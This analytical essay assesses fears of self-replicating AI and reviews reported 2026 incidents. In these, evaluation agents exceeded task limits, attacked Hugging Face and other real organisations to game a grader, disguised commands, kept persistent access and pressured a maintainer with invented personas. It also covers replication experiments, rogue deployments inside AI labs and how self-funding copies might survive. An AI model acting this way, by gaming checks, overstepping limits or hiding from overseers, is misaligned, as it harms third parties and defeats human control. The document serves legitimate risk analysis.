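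The evidence relevant to the fear that AI systems will copy themselves unasked comes from the Agent Matrix study and the experiments with Claude 3 Opus. They make such copying credible in particular circumstances, especially when it helps with an assigned job or when a model expects unwelcome retraining. They do not show that current systems generally try to spread.

None of these studies tested whether people could remove the copies, or whether the copies would do catastrophic harm. The Toronto worm could in principle reinfect a cleaned machine, but nobody was cleaning machines during the experiment. Palisade's figure of 13,000 copies comes from a simulation with no defenders. Uuk and colleagues point out that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities under fully realistic conditions. For self-replication, such a test could mean releasing an agent onto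 networks that other people depend on.

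## What have AI agents done outside their test environments?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each disclosed that agents being tested for hacking skills had acted against real organisations, which the testers had not intended.

Breaking into a computer is unauthorised access. Keeping a way back in, or leaving a program running there, is persistence. An AI system has replicated only if its own weights end up running on another machine.

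### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must use a specified flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden code. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and some of those may be impossible. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the filters that stop customers from using them for dangerous hacking and left out other safeguards, such as a second model that reviews risky actions. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

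Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an attack by AI agents on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages through a shared service for installing software. On 8 July agents reached the internet by exploiting flaws in the same service. By 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, puts their time inside its systems at about two and a half days. About 700 agents took part in the attack. About 95% of them ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

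In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had attacked Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how an automated grader worked, so that they could fool it. The agents had already worked out how to generate the correct code for any task, but they believed the grader would check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so they could have passed without the attack.

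The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and keys, and downloaded private data and four private code repositories. They also used other people's accounts on four outside services. The Record reported that Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the agents' roughly 17,600 actions failed. A Hugging Face employee told the magazine that every destructive command the agents sent to the company's cloud requested only a simulation.

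Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. After an alert on 19 July, OpenAI's security team investigated the company's agents, and on 20 July the team connected the agents to the attack, nine days after the first break-in.

### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which ended with Claude inside the real systems of three organisations. In each run Claude had to break into a machine on a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had switched off its usual misuse filters and monitoring, but the models still had their safety training.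 Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment.

The three models involved behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. In four runs it took login details and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Each time it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it did not stop for that reason.
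- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library for the Python programming language, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used stolen login details to get further into that company's systems.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

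Mythos 5 had considered whether it was on the real internet and reasoned that publishing the package there would be "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026.

The earliest incident, in April, went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic found all three on 23 and 24 July and began telling the victims on 27 July. The two victims it managed to reach had not noticed anything. The Python library's automatic defences had removed the malicious package, but this did not alert Anthropic.

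Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. This rate is a poor guide to how often Claude would attack a real system within its reach, because Anthropic does not say how many of the runs had a working internet connection.

### The UK institute's test

While comparing two simulated networks, UK AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access to see what seven models could do with the tools a human attacker would have. It also had the developers' misuse filters switched off. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs.

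Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. At least one such action occurred in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and 1 of 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%). These runs were not independent, because later agents found and used accounts and files left by the Mythos 5 agent that carried out most of the activity.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. The agent also sent harmful files to real people, one of whom grew suspicious and opened the code in a secure environment. The institute found no resulting harm, but admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

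The institute's security team spotted unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and ended every run within an hour. The unsanctioned actions had started on 25 July, so some went unnoticed for up to three days.

### Testers' errors and models' choices

Some critics think blaming the AI excuses its developers. In KTVU's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, the social scientist Hannes Cools said, "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," and added that the system had followed its instructions. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, was more struck by how much the agents had done without human direction.

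The testers made serious mistakes. None of the three organisations had monitoring that could catch these agents as they acted. OpenAI also missed several warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June staff traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym but decided not to stop the test. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of the service for installing software. Staff rebuilt the service and resumed hacking tests two days later. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

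Impossible tasks also made cheating more likely. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. At UK AISI, a faulty prompt led some agents to think they could succeed only by exceeding the task's limits, although agents also misbehaved in runs without that fault.

Cools's criticism is right about the safeguards but wrong about the instructions. OpenAI has not published the exact prompt, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), but Wijk and colleagues examined the instructions and found that they clearly told agents to use only the specified flaw. Many agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds, but did it anyway. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records the investigators examined,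 an agent had disguised commands. According to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, a few agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

Other agents in the same situation refused to join in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical". The instructions and missing safeguards therefore did not make the attack inevitable. But the agents' choices partly reflect OpenAI's earlier decisions, since the company found that its training had rewarded similar cheating. It also found that agents became over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during ExploitGym when it added the instructions and software that customers' versions use. That is good news about the safeguards, but it also means the models' behaviour depends heavily on them.

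Anthropic's testers deserve more of the blame for its incidents, since they gave Claude false information about where it was. Opus 4.7 is still at fault, because it carried on after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic noted that only its newest model stopped, and cautiously suggested that more advanced models may behave better. Three unplanned incidents are too few to show a trend. The UK results also cast doubt on this suggestion, because Mythos 5 is newer than Opus 4.7 and took nearly all the unsanctioned actions there.

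In all three organisations' tests, the agents mostly acted to complete a task or to get credit for it. Some of OpenAI's agents also took risks to help the group, even when this could make them fail their own tasks. This behaviour is evidence that agents will ignore limits and cooperate in ways nobody planned, but it is much weaker evidence that they want to survive or spread.

### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

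An earlier incident looked more like an AI system gathering resources for itself. At the end of 2025, researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba published a paper about ROME, an AI agent they had trained to do programming and other computer tasks. During training, Alibaba Cloud's firewall had flagged suspicious traffic from their servers. The researchers first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder, but then found that the alerts coincided with the agent running code.

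Researchers reported that an AI agent had opened a connection to an outside computer and used some of their processors to mine cryptocurrency. It did both without being prompted to. The known harm was wasted computing power and higher costs.

Mining can earn money to buy more computing power, so this resembles one part of rogue replication. But the researchers described it as a side effect of training and did not report that the agent had copied its weights or spent any earnings. Their account is brief, and outsiders would need the underlying logs to rule out an intruder as the cause.

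### Did any model copy its own weights?

Anthropic states that Claude did not copy itself elsewhere in any of its three incidents. UK AISI reports that no agent tried to break out of its test environment or attack the institute's own systems. The institute's agents also ran on closed models, so they presumably had no access to the weights.

The OpenAI incident is harder to judge because its agents went further. They clearly gained lasting access to Hugging Face's systems. Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* quotes the company's finding that the agent spent the last day securing that access. It set up a small control program that kept fetching and running new code. This let the agents control many of Hugging Face's servers, but there is no evidence that their model ran there. The attack slowed considerably when a large share of the agents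 suddenly stopped running at OpenAI early on 12 July.

The agents also attacked OpenAI itself. By 19 July they had full administrator access to a group of research machines that supported the test environments. Agents using a different unreleased model had found material that earlier agents left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the software service. Access could therefore outlast the agents that first obtained it, without any one agent having to keep running. OpenAI later removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

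OpenAI's technical report does not say whether any agent copied its weights out. Its detailed timeline has no entries between the morning of 13 July and noon on 19 July, even though the company says agents were targeting its networks during that period. Wijk and colleagues cannot fill the gap because OpenAI limited their investigation to events up to 13 July. Platformer called OpenAI's account of the later period minimal and quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who said the public evidence was consistent with agents having copied out their weights.

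Patel doubted that they had, because "we'd see the fires from space by now". That is a weak reason, since a stolen copy might sit unused on a disk or run without doing anything conspicuous. There are better reasons for doubt:

- Motive. The agents' main projects were about fooling the grader, and a copy of their weights elsewhere would not have helped with that.
- Location. The machines they controlled ran the commands that models issued, which is a different job from running the models. OpenAI has not said whether the passwords and keys they found there could have given them access to the weights.
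- Size. The largest download whose size OpenAI gives was 731 megabytes. The largest set of weights in Palisade's experiments was more than 160 times as big, and those of a leading closed model are probably bigger still.

A transfer that large should be noticeable, but OpenAI had already gone days without noticing that its agents were attacking another company, so the lack of an alert is weak evidence that no such transfer took place.

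OpenAI has since shut down the prototype, encrypted it and moved its weights to restricted storage. These measures protect the copies OpenAI knows about, but they could not recover one that had already left its systems. In September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still called the Hugging Face intrusion the most severe activity of its kind that the company had identified. Stolen weights would probably have ranked higher, so this suggests that OpenAI had found no such theft, but it does not show that OpenAI looked for one and ruled it out.

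A blog post, *…but have the weights left the server?*, argues that OpenAI should have to demonstrate that no copy escaped. It calls an escape unlikely, but objects that people are treating the incident as over without having checked. The request seems reasonable, since independent experts could search the relevant network records, if they survive, for transfers large enough to contain the weights. There is no evidence that a model copied itself out of OpenAI, but nobody has published a check that rules it out.

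A model could escape human control while still running on its developer's computers. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), one of the outside investigators describes a "rogue deployment", in which agents secretly keep running on the company's own processors. In late August she predicted that leading agents would probably be able to set one up within six months. She also thought that the OpenAI agents had not tried very hard to hide from people, but could have hidden if they had been trying to fool human investigators. A rogue deployment would not require moving the weights or finding suitable hardware, but the developer could end it by shutting down the right machines if it knew which ones they were.

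### Malware that uses language models

Attackers have started to build language models into their malware, but the best-documented examples do not use the models to spread. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team reported a program called LameHug, which could not spread by itself and had been emailed to Ukrainian officials by attackers. It used an AI model hosted on Hugging Face to write commands for finding and collecting files. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group associated with Russian military intelligence.

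PROMPTFLUX, which Google described in November 2025, is closer to an AI-driven worm. It prompted Google's Gemini model to rewrite its code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. It tried to spread without AI's help, by copying itself to removable drives and shared network folders, as older programs had done for decades. Google judged that it was still experimental and could not yet break into a victim's network.

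Researchers at New York University built PromptLock as a prototype, but in August 2025 the security company ESET announced it as the first known ransomware powered by AI. ESET later corrected its account.

Human attackers have had more success using AI agents directly. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Claude did most of the technical work, but people chose the targets and approved important steps.

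In each of the real attacks, the model stayed on a company's servers and the attackers sent it requests. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the Claude attacks once it found them. An attacker who ran an open-weight model on stolen machines, as the Toronto researchers did in a test, would not need such an account.

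## Would what stopped earlier worms stop a self-copying AI?

Banning accounts would not stop an open-weight model running on stolen machines. Stopping it would depend on what stopped earlier worms: patches, a shortage of fresh targets, clogged networks, filters, programming mistakes, and attackers' preference for quieter crimes. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, doubts that these will be enough for much longer. Landymore's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes his warning that soon "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI".

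Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) gives the usual reason a self-copying AI would be hard to stop, which is that shutting down one infected computer doesn't remove the copies on others. But that was also true of earlier worms, and each of the things that stopped them either slowed their copying or sped up their removal.

### Patching: weakened

As Guan and colleagues point out, repairing a short list of flaws was enough to interrupt earlier worms, but an AI agent can try other flaws. Suppose that ten different flaws each exist on 10% of machines, independently of one another. A worm that exploits only one flaw can enter 10% of machines, and a patch for that flaw would stop the worm from spreading if everyone installed it. An agent that can exploit all ten can enter 65% of machines, and the same patch would reduce that only to 61%.

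Patching still helps, but defenders have to do much more of it. If they halved the frequency of all ten flaws, the agent could enter 40% of machines. Measures that work whatever the attacker's method, such as limiting which machines can connect to each other, become more valuable. Guan and colleagues recommend wider use of network isolation and "zero trust", in which a machine has to prove its right to each connection even inside the company's network.

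Agents may also leave less time for patching. The Toronto worm exploited flaws that had become public only weeks before. For two of the three flaws, a document containing public attack instructions was enough help to get it started. Some flaws have no patch when an agent finds them. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents exploited at least one previously unknown flaw to get out of their test environments.

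Coding mistakes are also less likely to stop a self-copying AI than an earlier worm. Faulty attack code caused 66% of the failed break-ins in the Toronto experiment, but the agents could rewrite the code and try again.

### Rohlf's sceptical case

In *AI Replication*, the security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) complained that predictions of uncontrolled copying rarely consider computer science, economics or the history of worms. An agent needs processors, memory and storage to copy itself. Rohlf saw three ways to get them: earn money legally, steal money, or take over other people's machines. He thought breaking into those machines would be the hard part.

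He thought money would be fairly easy to get. Online jobs that pay pennies might be enough for software that works around the clock, and one reward for reporting a security flaw could pay for months of computing. Crime would pay better, and prison would not deter a program. He doubted only that legal work would cover the cost of training new models.

Rohlf was more doubtful about break-ins because large worms had already become rarer. He gave several reasons for the decline. Useful security flaws had become too valuable for spying and sabotage to waste on a worm that is easily noticed. Operating systems had started to randomise where programs sit in memory, which makes many attacks unreliable. Computers had become more varied, owners patched faster, and defenders had learned to work together against outbreaks. He accepted that none of this makes a worm impossible.

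Rohlf's main argument about AI was that an agent, like a human attacker, would find it hard to build a reliable attack on a remote server without seeing how its software is set up. This difficulty is one reason human attackers often prefer to trick employees. But an agent could examine its own test environment at length, so Rohlf considered escape from that environment the more tangible short-term concern.

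The events of 2026 support part of Rohlf's argument. OpenAI's agents first got out by attacking a service inside their own test environment, and the PHP flaws were hard to exploit partly because an attacker had to guess how each server arranged its memory. But OpenAI's agents then broke into Hugging Face, so Rohlf's statement that no existing model could attack systems in real time is out of date. His conclusion that autonomous replication was extremely unlikely in the short to medium term now depends much more on hardware and money.

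### The size of the copy: a new brake

Slammer's program was 376 bytes long, or 404 with the addressing information that each packet carries. The largest set of weights in Palisade's experiment was about 119 gigabytes, more than 300 million times as much. A byte is eight bits, so sending the weights means sending 952 billion bits:

- At 1 gigabit per second, the transfer takes 952 seconds, or about 16 minutes.
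- At 100 megabits per second, it takes 9,520 seconds, or about 2.6 hours.

In those 2.6 hours, the slower connection could in principle send almost 300 million Slammer packets. An AI that has to transfer a file this large cannot spread across the internet in ten minutes.

A self-copying AI could still spread faster than most organisations respond. Air and colleagues report that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes in total. They also cite a report by the security company Mandiant in which organisations took a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. Smaller models would transfer faster. At roughly the same number of bytes per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters would take up about 27 gigabytes and cross the faster connection in under four minutes.

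Congestion would probably slow a self-copying AI less than it slowed Slammer, because an agent that chooses its targets and spends most of an hour on each doesn't need to flood the network with traffic.

### Machines that can run the model: intact for now

Air and colleagues write that only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have processors that could run a copy, so they expect targets to be hard to find outside the laboratory.

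Guan and colleagues stress instead that millions of the kinds of processor they used have shipped over the past four years. Both statements can be true, because a powerful processor in a data centre may not accept connections from strangers. If a million machines could run the model, 1 in 100 of them were reachable from the internet, and 1 in 100 of those had a weakness the agent could exploit, there would be 100 targets. A population that doubled every hour would use them up in less than seven hours. I made up these proportions, and the real ones could be much higher or lower. But the example shows why the number of processors sold is a poor guide to the number of possible victims.

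Copies could get around the shortage by sharing processors. In the Toronto design, weaker machines send queries to stronger ones, and if one of the stronger machines is overloaded or goes offline, the queries go to another. If each of the 100 machines in my example served ten weaker ones, the worm could occupy 1,100 machines.

Guan and colleagues say that disabling any subset of the infected machines would not neutralise such a worm, but this cannot be true of the subset that runs the model. If defenders disabled all of those machines, the others would have no source of instructions. Sharing the model makes a larger outbreak possible, but it also means defenders can look first for a small group of machines, and the steady flow of questions and answers might lead to them.

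The other way around the shortage is to use smaller models, which are getting better at copying themselves. One Qwen model with 35 billion parameters left no working copies in 25 runs. Its successor, with the same number of parameters, succeeded in 4 of 31. That successor and Qwen3.6-27B, which succeeded more often, each ran on a single data-centre processor that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. Air and colleagues note that both models are also below the size that the research group Epoch AI expects a top consumer graphics card to handle, though Palisade did not test them on one. If capable models can run on ordinary gaming computers, there will be far more machines for them to copy themselves to.

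### Buying computers instead of stealing them: unknown

An agent with money can rent a machine instead of finding a vulnerable one. METR's *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) lists three things an AI system would have to do by itself: make money, turn money or other resources into more computing power, and install itself on new systems and improve itself. The list leaves out escaping from the developer because somebody might leak or steal the weights.

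In 2024 Clymer, Wijk and Barnes set out METR's rogue replication scenario. As METR now describes it, AI systems would also have to keep their resources and evade attempts to shut them down. Keeping the resources may be the hardest part, because a hosting company can close a suspicious customer's account.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, work through how a population of copies might pay its way. Copies could do freelance work, publish articles or trade, receive payment in cryptocurrency, and spend it on providers that accept cryptocurrency without a bank account. An agent breaks even when

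E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

- E[R] is its expected revenue over some period, such as a week.
- C_inf is the cost of running the language model.
- C_tool is the cost of outside tools and services.
- C_cloud is the cost of renting servers and storage.
- C_tx is the cost of transaction fees.
- C_retry is the cost of failed attempts.

One of their examples is an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Renting the single processor that Palisade's smaller models needed would cost between $168 and $336 for the same week. At the lowest price, the agent would have had about $32 left for everything else, and at the highest it would have lost money. It could not have afforded a second processor for a copy of itself at either price.

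As with an ordinary worm, a population of copies survives only if new ones appear faster than people take old ones down. Suppose each copy can afford to create another every five days and lasts ten days on average before a provider or the police shut it down. The number of copies would double about every week. If defenders cut average survival to four days, the number would halve about every two weeks.

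There is little evidence that agents can earn a steady income. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which a leading agent completed only 2.5% of freelance projects to a professional standard, though models have improved greatly since then. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes server software designed to pay for its own hosting in Bitcoin and copy itself without human help. Its developers ran it on replicas of the Bitcoin network and the hosting market, so they have not tested it with real customers or a real provider's fraud department.

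ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* points out that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July earned nothing, held no funds and bought no computing power. It nevertheless argues that only four purchasing decisions separate them from an agent nobody can switch off, since the necessary payment systems and services are already on sale. This understates the difficulty, because an agent that has all of these may still fail to earn enough to keep running.

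When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, it still named rogue replication as one of the two main threats it watched for, but thought it very unlikely within six months if progress stayed on trend. It estimated that by April 2026 the best agents might have an even chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours, which it thought was not enough for rogue replication. Agents also did worse in messy real-world settings than on tests, and a rogue population would have to evade fraud investigators and the police. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post on the evaluation.

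That six-month forecast has now expired, and part of the reasoning behind it has weakened. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, describes agents completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks, at least where progress was easy to check. The agents were still much weaker at stealth, strategic judgment and anticipating an opponent, the abilities a rogue population would need most.

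### Detection and removal: unknown

A self-copying AI would be conspicuous in some ways. Air and colleagues list these signs: large file transfers, unusual processor use, new programs for running models, and scanning for other machines. But companies that work with AI do most of these things every day, so the signs would be harder to notice there.

Filtering would also be harder than it was with Slammer, because Palisade's agents moved the weights in several ways and set up each copy with different folders and start-up scripts. A rule that recognised one copy could miss the next. An unexpected 119-gigabyte transfer should still stand out on most networks, whatever method the agent uses.

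No one has yet tested how well defenders could remove such a worm. Copies of the Toronto worm shared stolen passwords, so a machine that was cleaned without changing its passwords could soon be infected again. But the researchers deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding or resisting removal. A criminal version might be harder to remove, but it would also face active defenders.

Built-in switches are no more dependable than they were with earlier worms. Rohlf suggests designing models so that other computers can identify them or limit what they do. He admits that criminals could remove such features or use models without them.

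### AI-assisted defence: unknown

Rohlf expects AI to help defenders a great deal and attackers only slightly. His point about access gives this some support. A system's owner can let an AI agent read the code, inspect the settings and test the system all day, while an attacker has to work from outside and avoid detection.

In the PHP emergency, AI models helped researchers find the flaws before any known break-in, but many owners were slow to install the fix. Hosting companies that installed it for their customers did much better, so AI that finds flaws faster will help most where somebody also installs the fixes automatically.

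Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm into a tool that finds and repairs network weaknesses. It would be wise to stop such a tool from spreading by itself, because Welchia, a worm written to remove Blaster and install Microsoft's patch, disrupted several US agencies in 2003.

Attackers benefit from AI too, because it can help them turn a published flaw into a working attack before most owners have patched their systems. Whether defenders or attackers gain more probably depends on how quickly ordinary organisations act, and they have generally been slow.

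### Would anyone release it? Unknown

Air and colleagues argue that states and criminals both have reasons to release AI worms, such as spying, evading sanctions, and keeping access to networks while defenders try to shut them out. But experts told Live Science to worry more about automated versions of familiar attacks, and they are probably right about most criminals. Most criminals want to choose their victims, collect the money and avoid attention, all of which are harder with a worm that spreads without direction.

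Profiting from copies also tends to require some control over them. Qu and colleagues describe three ways to divide the income of self-funding copies. All the copies can share one wallet with their creator, each can keep its own wallet and pay the creator a share, or each can keep everything. Qu and colleagues expect the arrangements that pay the creator to appear first. These arrangements also leave a financial link that investigators might trace. Copies that keep everything would be the hardest to stop, but nobody would make money by releasing them.

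Guan and colleagues are more worried because a worm that runs on stolen processors costs its author nothing for each new infection, but that was already true of Slammer. The difference is that AI could reduce the many hours skilled people used to spend tailoring an attack to each victim.

Some people would not need a commercial reason to release a self-copying AI, just as Morris and the Russian officers behind NotPetya did not need one to release their worms. Qu and colleagues think somebody might release a self-funding agent as an open-ended experiment. Ordinary criminals' incentives therefore make a release less likely, but one person with different incentives could be enough to cause one.

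### Staying inside the AI company

An AI system acting on its own initiative faces the extra obstacle of first getting its weights out of the company that made it. The most capable models also need specialised hardware to run. Air and colleagues suggest that such a system might instead train or adopt a smaller model, though that model would not be an exact copy.

A self-copying AI could avoid these problems by staying where it is, in the kind of rogue deployment that Cotra described. Stopping it would then depend almost entirely on detecting and removing it. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort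 to shut it down. The companies could redact information and withdraw without explanation. METR also expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

The July attack came after that assessment. According to NPR, Cotra wrote that it felt more than halfway to an AI takeover that starts with the AI company itself. This is a judgment about how alarming the incident was, as there is no scale for measuring that distance. Sourbut (2026) is more precise. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, he classes breaking out of a test environment and breaking into other systems as having already happened, and full escape and infiltration from inside as still hypothetical, though perhaps near.

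## Does the alarm about self-replicating AI fit the pattern of a moral panic?

A moral panic needs a public that shares a fear, and a press and politicians who act on it. Cotra's remark that the July attack felt more than halfway to an AI takeover is the sort of statement that critics call panic, but one investigator's judgement is not enough to make a moral panic. Polls, headlines and bills partly measure how the public, press and politicians have reacted, provided that fear of self-copying AI is counted separately from worry about AI in general.

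### What people tell pollsters

Americans worry a lot about AI, mostly about work and household bills. Gallup (2026) found that 79% expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. In a March Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 70% said AI would probably mean fewer job opportunities, and 55% thought it would do more harm than good in their daily lives (Bloomberg Government, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*, 2026).

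Worries about AI rank differently depending on what the pollster asks. In a poll covered by RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 29% were most concerned about higher electricity costs, 24% about blackouts and 21% about jobs. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, reports that voters worry most about the reliability of AI models, followed by job losses.

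None of these results concerns replication, and the closest are vague. In a 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll of more than 4,400 adults, 67% thought AI would have consequences beyond our control, according to Futurism. *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), a University of Wisconsin report, found that 69.5% expected the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended outcomes. But 51.7% expected valuable ones, so at least a fifth of the respondents must have expected both. Someone who gives these answers could be thinking of escaped software, unemployment or faked videos.

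In a YouGov poll, 41% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that technology would cause the end of the human race. The question covered any technology, so the figure presumably includes people who fear nuclear weapons. About twice as many were concerned about misinformation (84%) and personal privacy (83%).

The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that people who scored well on a test of knowledge about AI called more strongly for heavy regulation than low scorers, who were lukewarm. This is the opposite of what we would expect if ignorance were driving the alarm. The institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI, so this result supports its position, but it also reported that frequent users and self-described experts held views closer to those of the low scorers.

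### Headlines and findings

Press coverage exaggerated the replication studies, mostly in headlines and opening lines. Space.com presented the 2024 Fudan study as "a milestone that has experts terrified". The article quotes only the study's own authors, who hoped their findings would be a "timely alert" but did not express terror. Readers learn later in the article that the researchers had instructed the models to replicate.

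The Palisade study got similar treatment in May 2026. Futurism began by reporting that AI models could copy themselves onto other machines "without any help from human co-conspirators", then explained that the researchers had told them to do it and had planted the flaws. Euronews introduced the study as one of "AI chatbots copying themselves", but its article correctly reported the success rates and explained that the researchers had used custom software instead of public chatbots. Live Science's headline included the experts' view that it was "too soon to panic".

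Nearly all these distortions make the AI seem to act on its own initiative, something the experiments did not test. A reader who saw only the headlines would think that AI systems had decided to reproduce. Still, the distortion is mild compared with the Michelangelo scare, when newspapers printed a figure hundreds of times too high. Anyone who read these articles to the end would have learned most of the experiments' important limitations.

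### The letter, the red lines and the bills

The most prominent statement of alarm in 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", came from inside the AI companies. Its signatories included senior executives, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They published it on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and warned that automated AI research might advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing development, in case it becomes necessary. They did not call for an immediate slowdown or mention replication.

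The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reprinted the statement with an objection from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought it too soft. Soares believes "emerging risks" was a polite phrase for what many signatories fear: AIs that hide their tracks, replicate, improve themselves and eventually cover the continents with data centres that build more data centres. He is guessing at what other people think, and he conflates two very different abilities, since an AI that can copy a file to a rented server is still far from being able to construct a building.

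Scientists such as Russell and Bengio have proposed most of the explicit red lines on replication. Bengio's would forbid even the ability to replicate unaided, but open-weight models have made it hard to apply. Anyone can already download the Qwen models that copied themselves in Palisade's tests, and no government can recall them. A ban on the ability could now cover only future models, whereas a ban on releasing a self-copying system could still apply to everyone.

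Lawmakers have mostly targeted something other than self-replication. The best-known American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and pause advanced development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two examples of dangerous capabilities that the agency would remove: subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. The summary does not mention replication.

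The bill itself is broader. It would outlaw any system with at least one of six "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). These include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Neither is self-replication, though an AI worm would need to be able to hack. The article objects that the bill would ban existing products because of what later ones might do, since its sponsors have said that today's models have both abilities.

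Representative Ro Khanna's planned bill also targets self-improvement, and would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026). In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. The bill defines superintelligence by the capacity to seriously damage national security by defeating or sidelining the human authorities, as Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains. An AI that nobody could remove might meet that definition, but the ability to copy itself would not be enough.

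*The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from the office of Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, proposes research grants and a programme at NIST to detect and prevent "self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation, self-replication" in AI systems. Its argument is careless. It claims that almost nobody is working on catastrophic risks, although METR has tested for autonomous replication since 2023 and the British government pays for similar tests. It also lists self-awareness as a concern, though an AI does not need self-awareness to spread. Despite the poor argument, the proposal is modest, at a few million dollars' worth of research.

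### Concern, hostility, consensus and volatility

Goode and Ben-Yehuda's first criterion for a moral panic is heightened concern, which worry about AI in general plainly meets. The polls don't show that self-copying AI accounts for much of that worry, and only Sherman's bill lists replication among its targets. Concern about replication has certainly grown among specialists and people who follow them, but a moral panic has to involve more people than that.

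Hostility requires a folk devil, and there is more than one candidate here. Some politicians cast the machine as one. Sherman's office warns of a "creature" with its own objectives and recalls what happened to the Neanderthals when a more intelligent species arrived. Pinsent Masons quotes a speech for the British bill that described superintelligence as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command".

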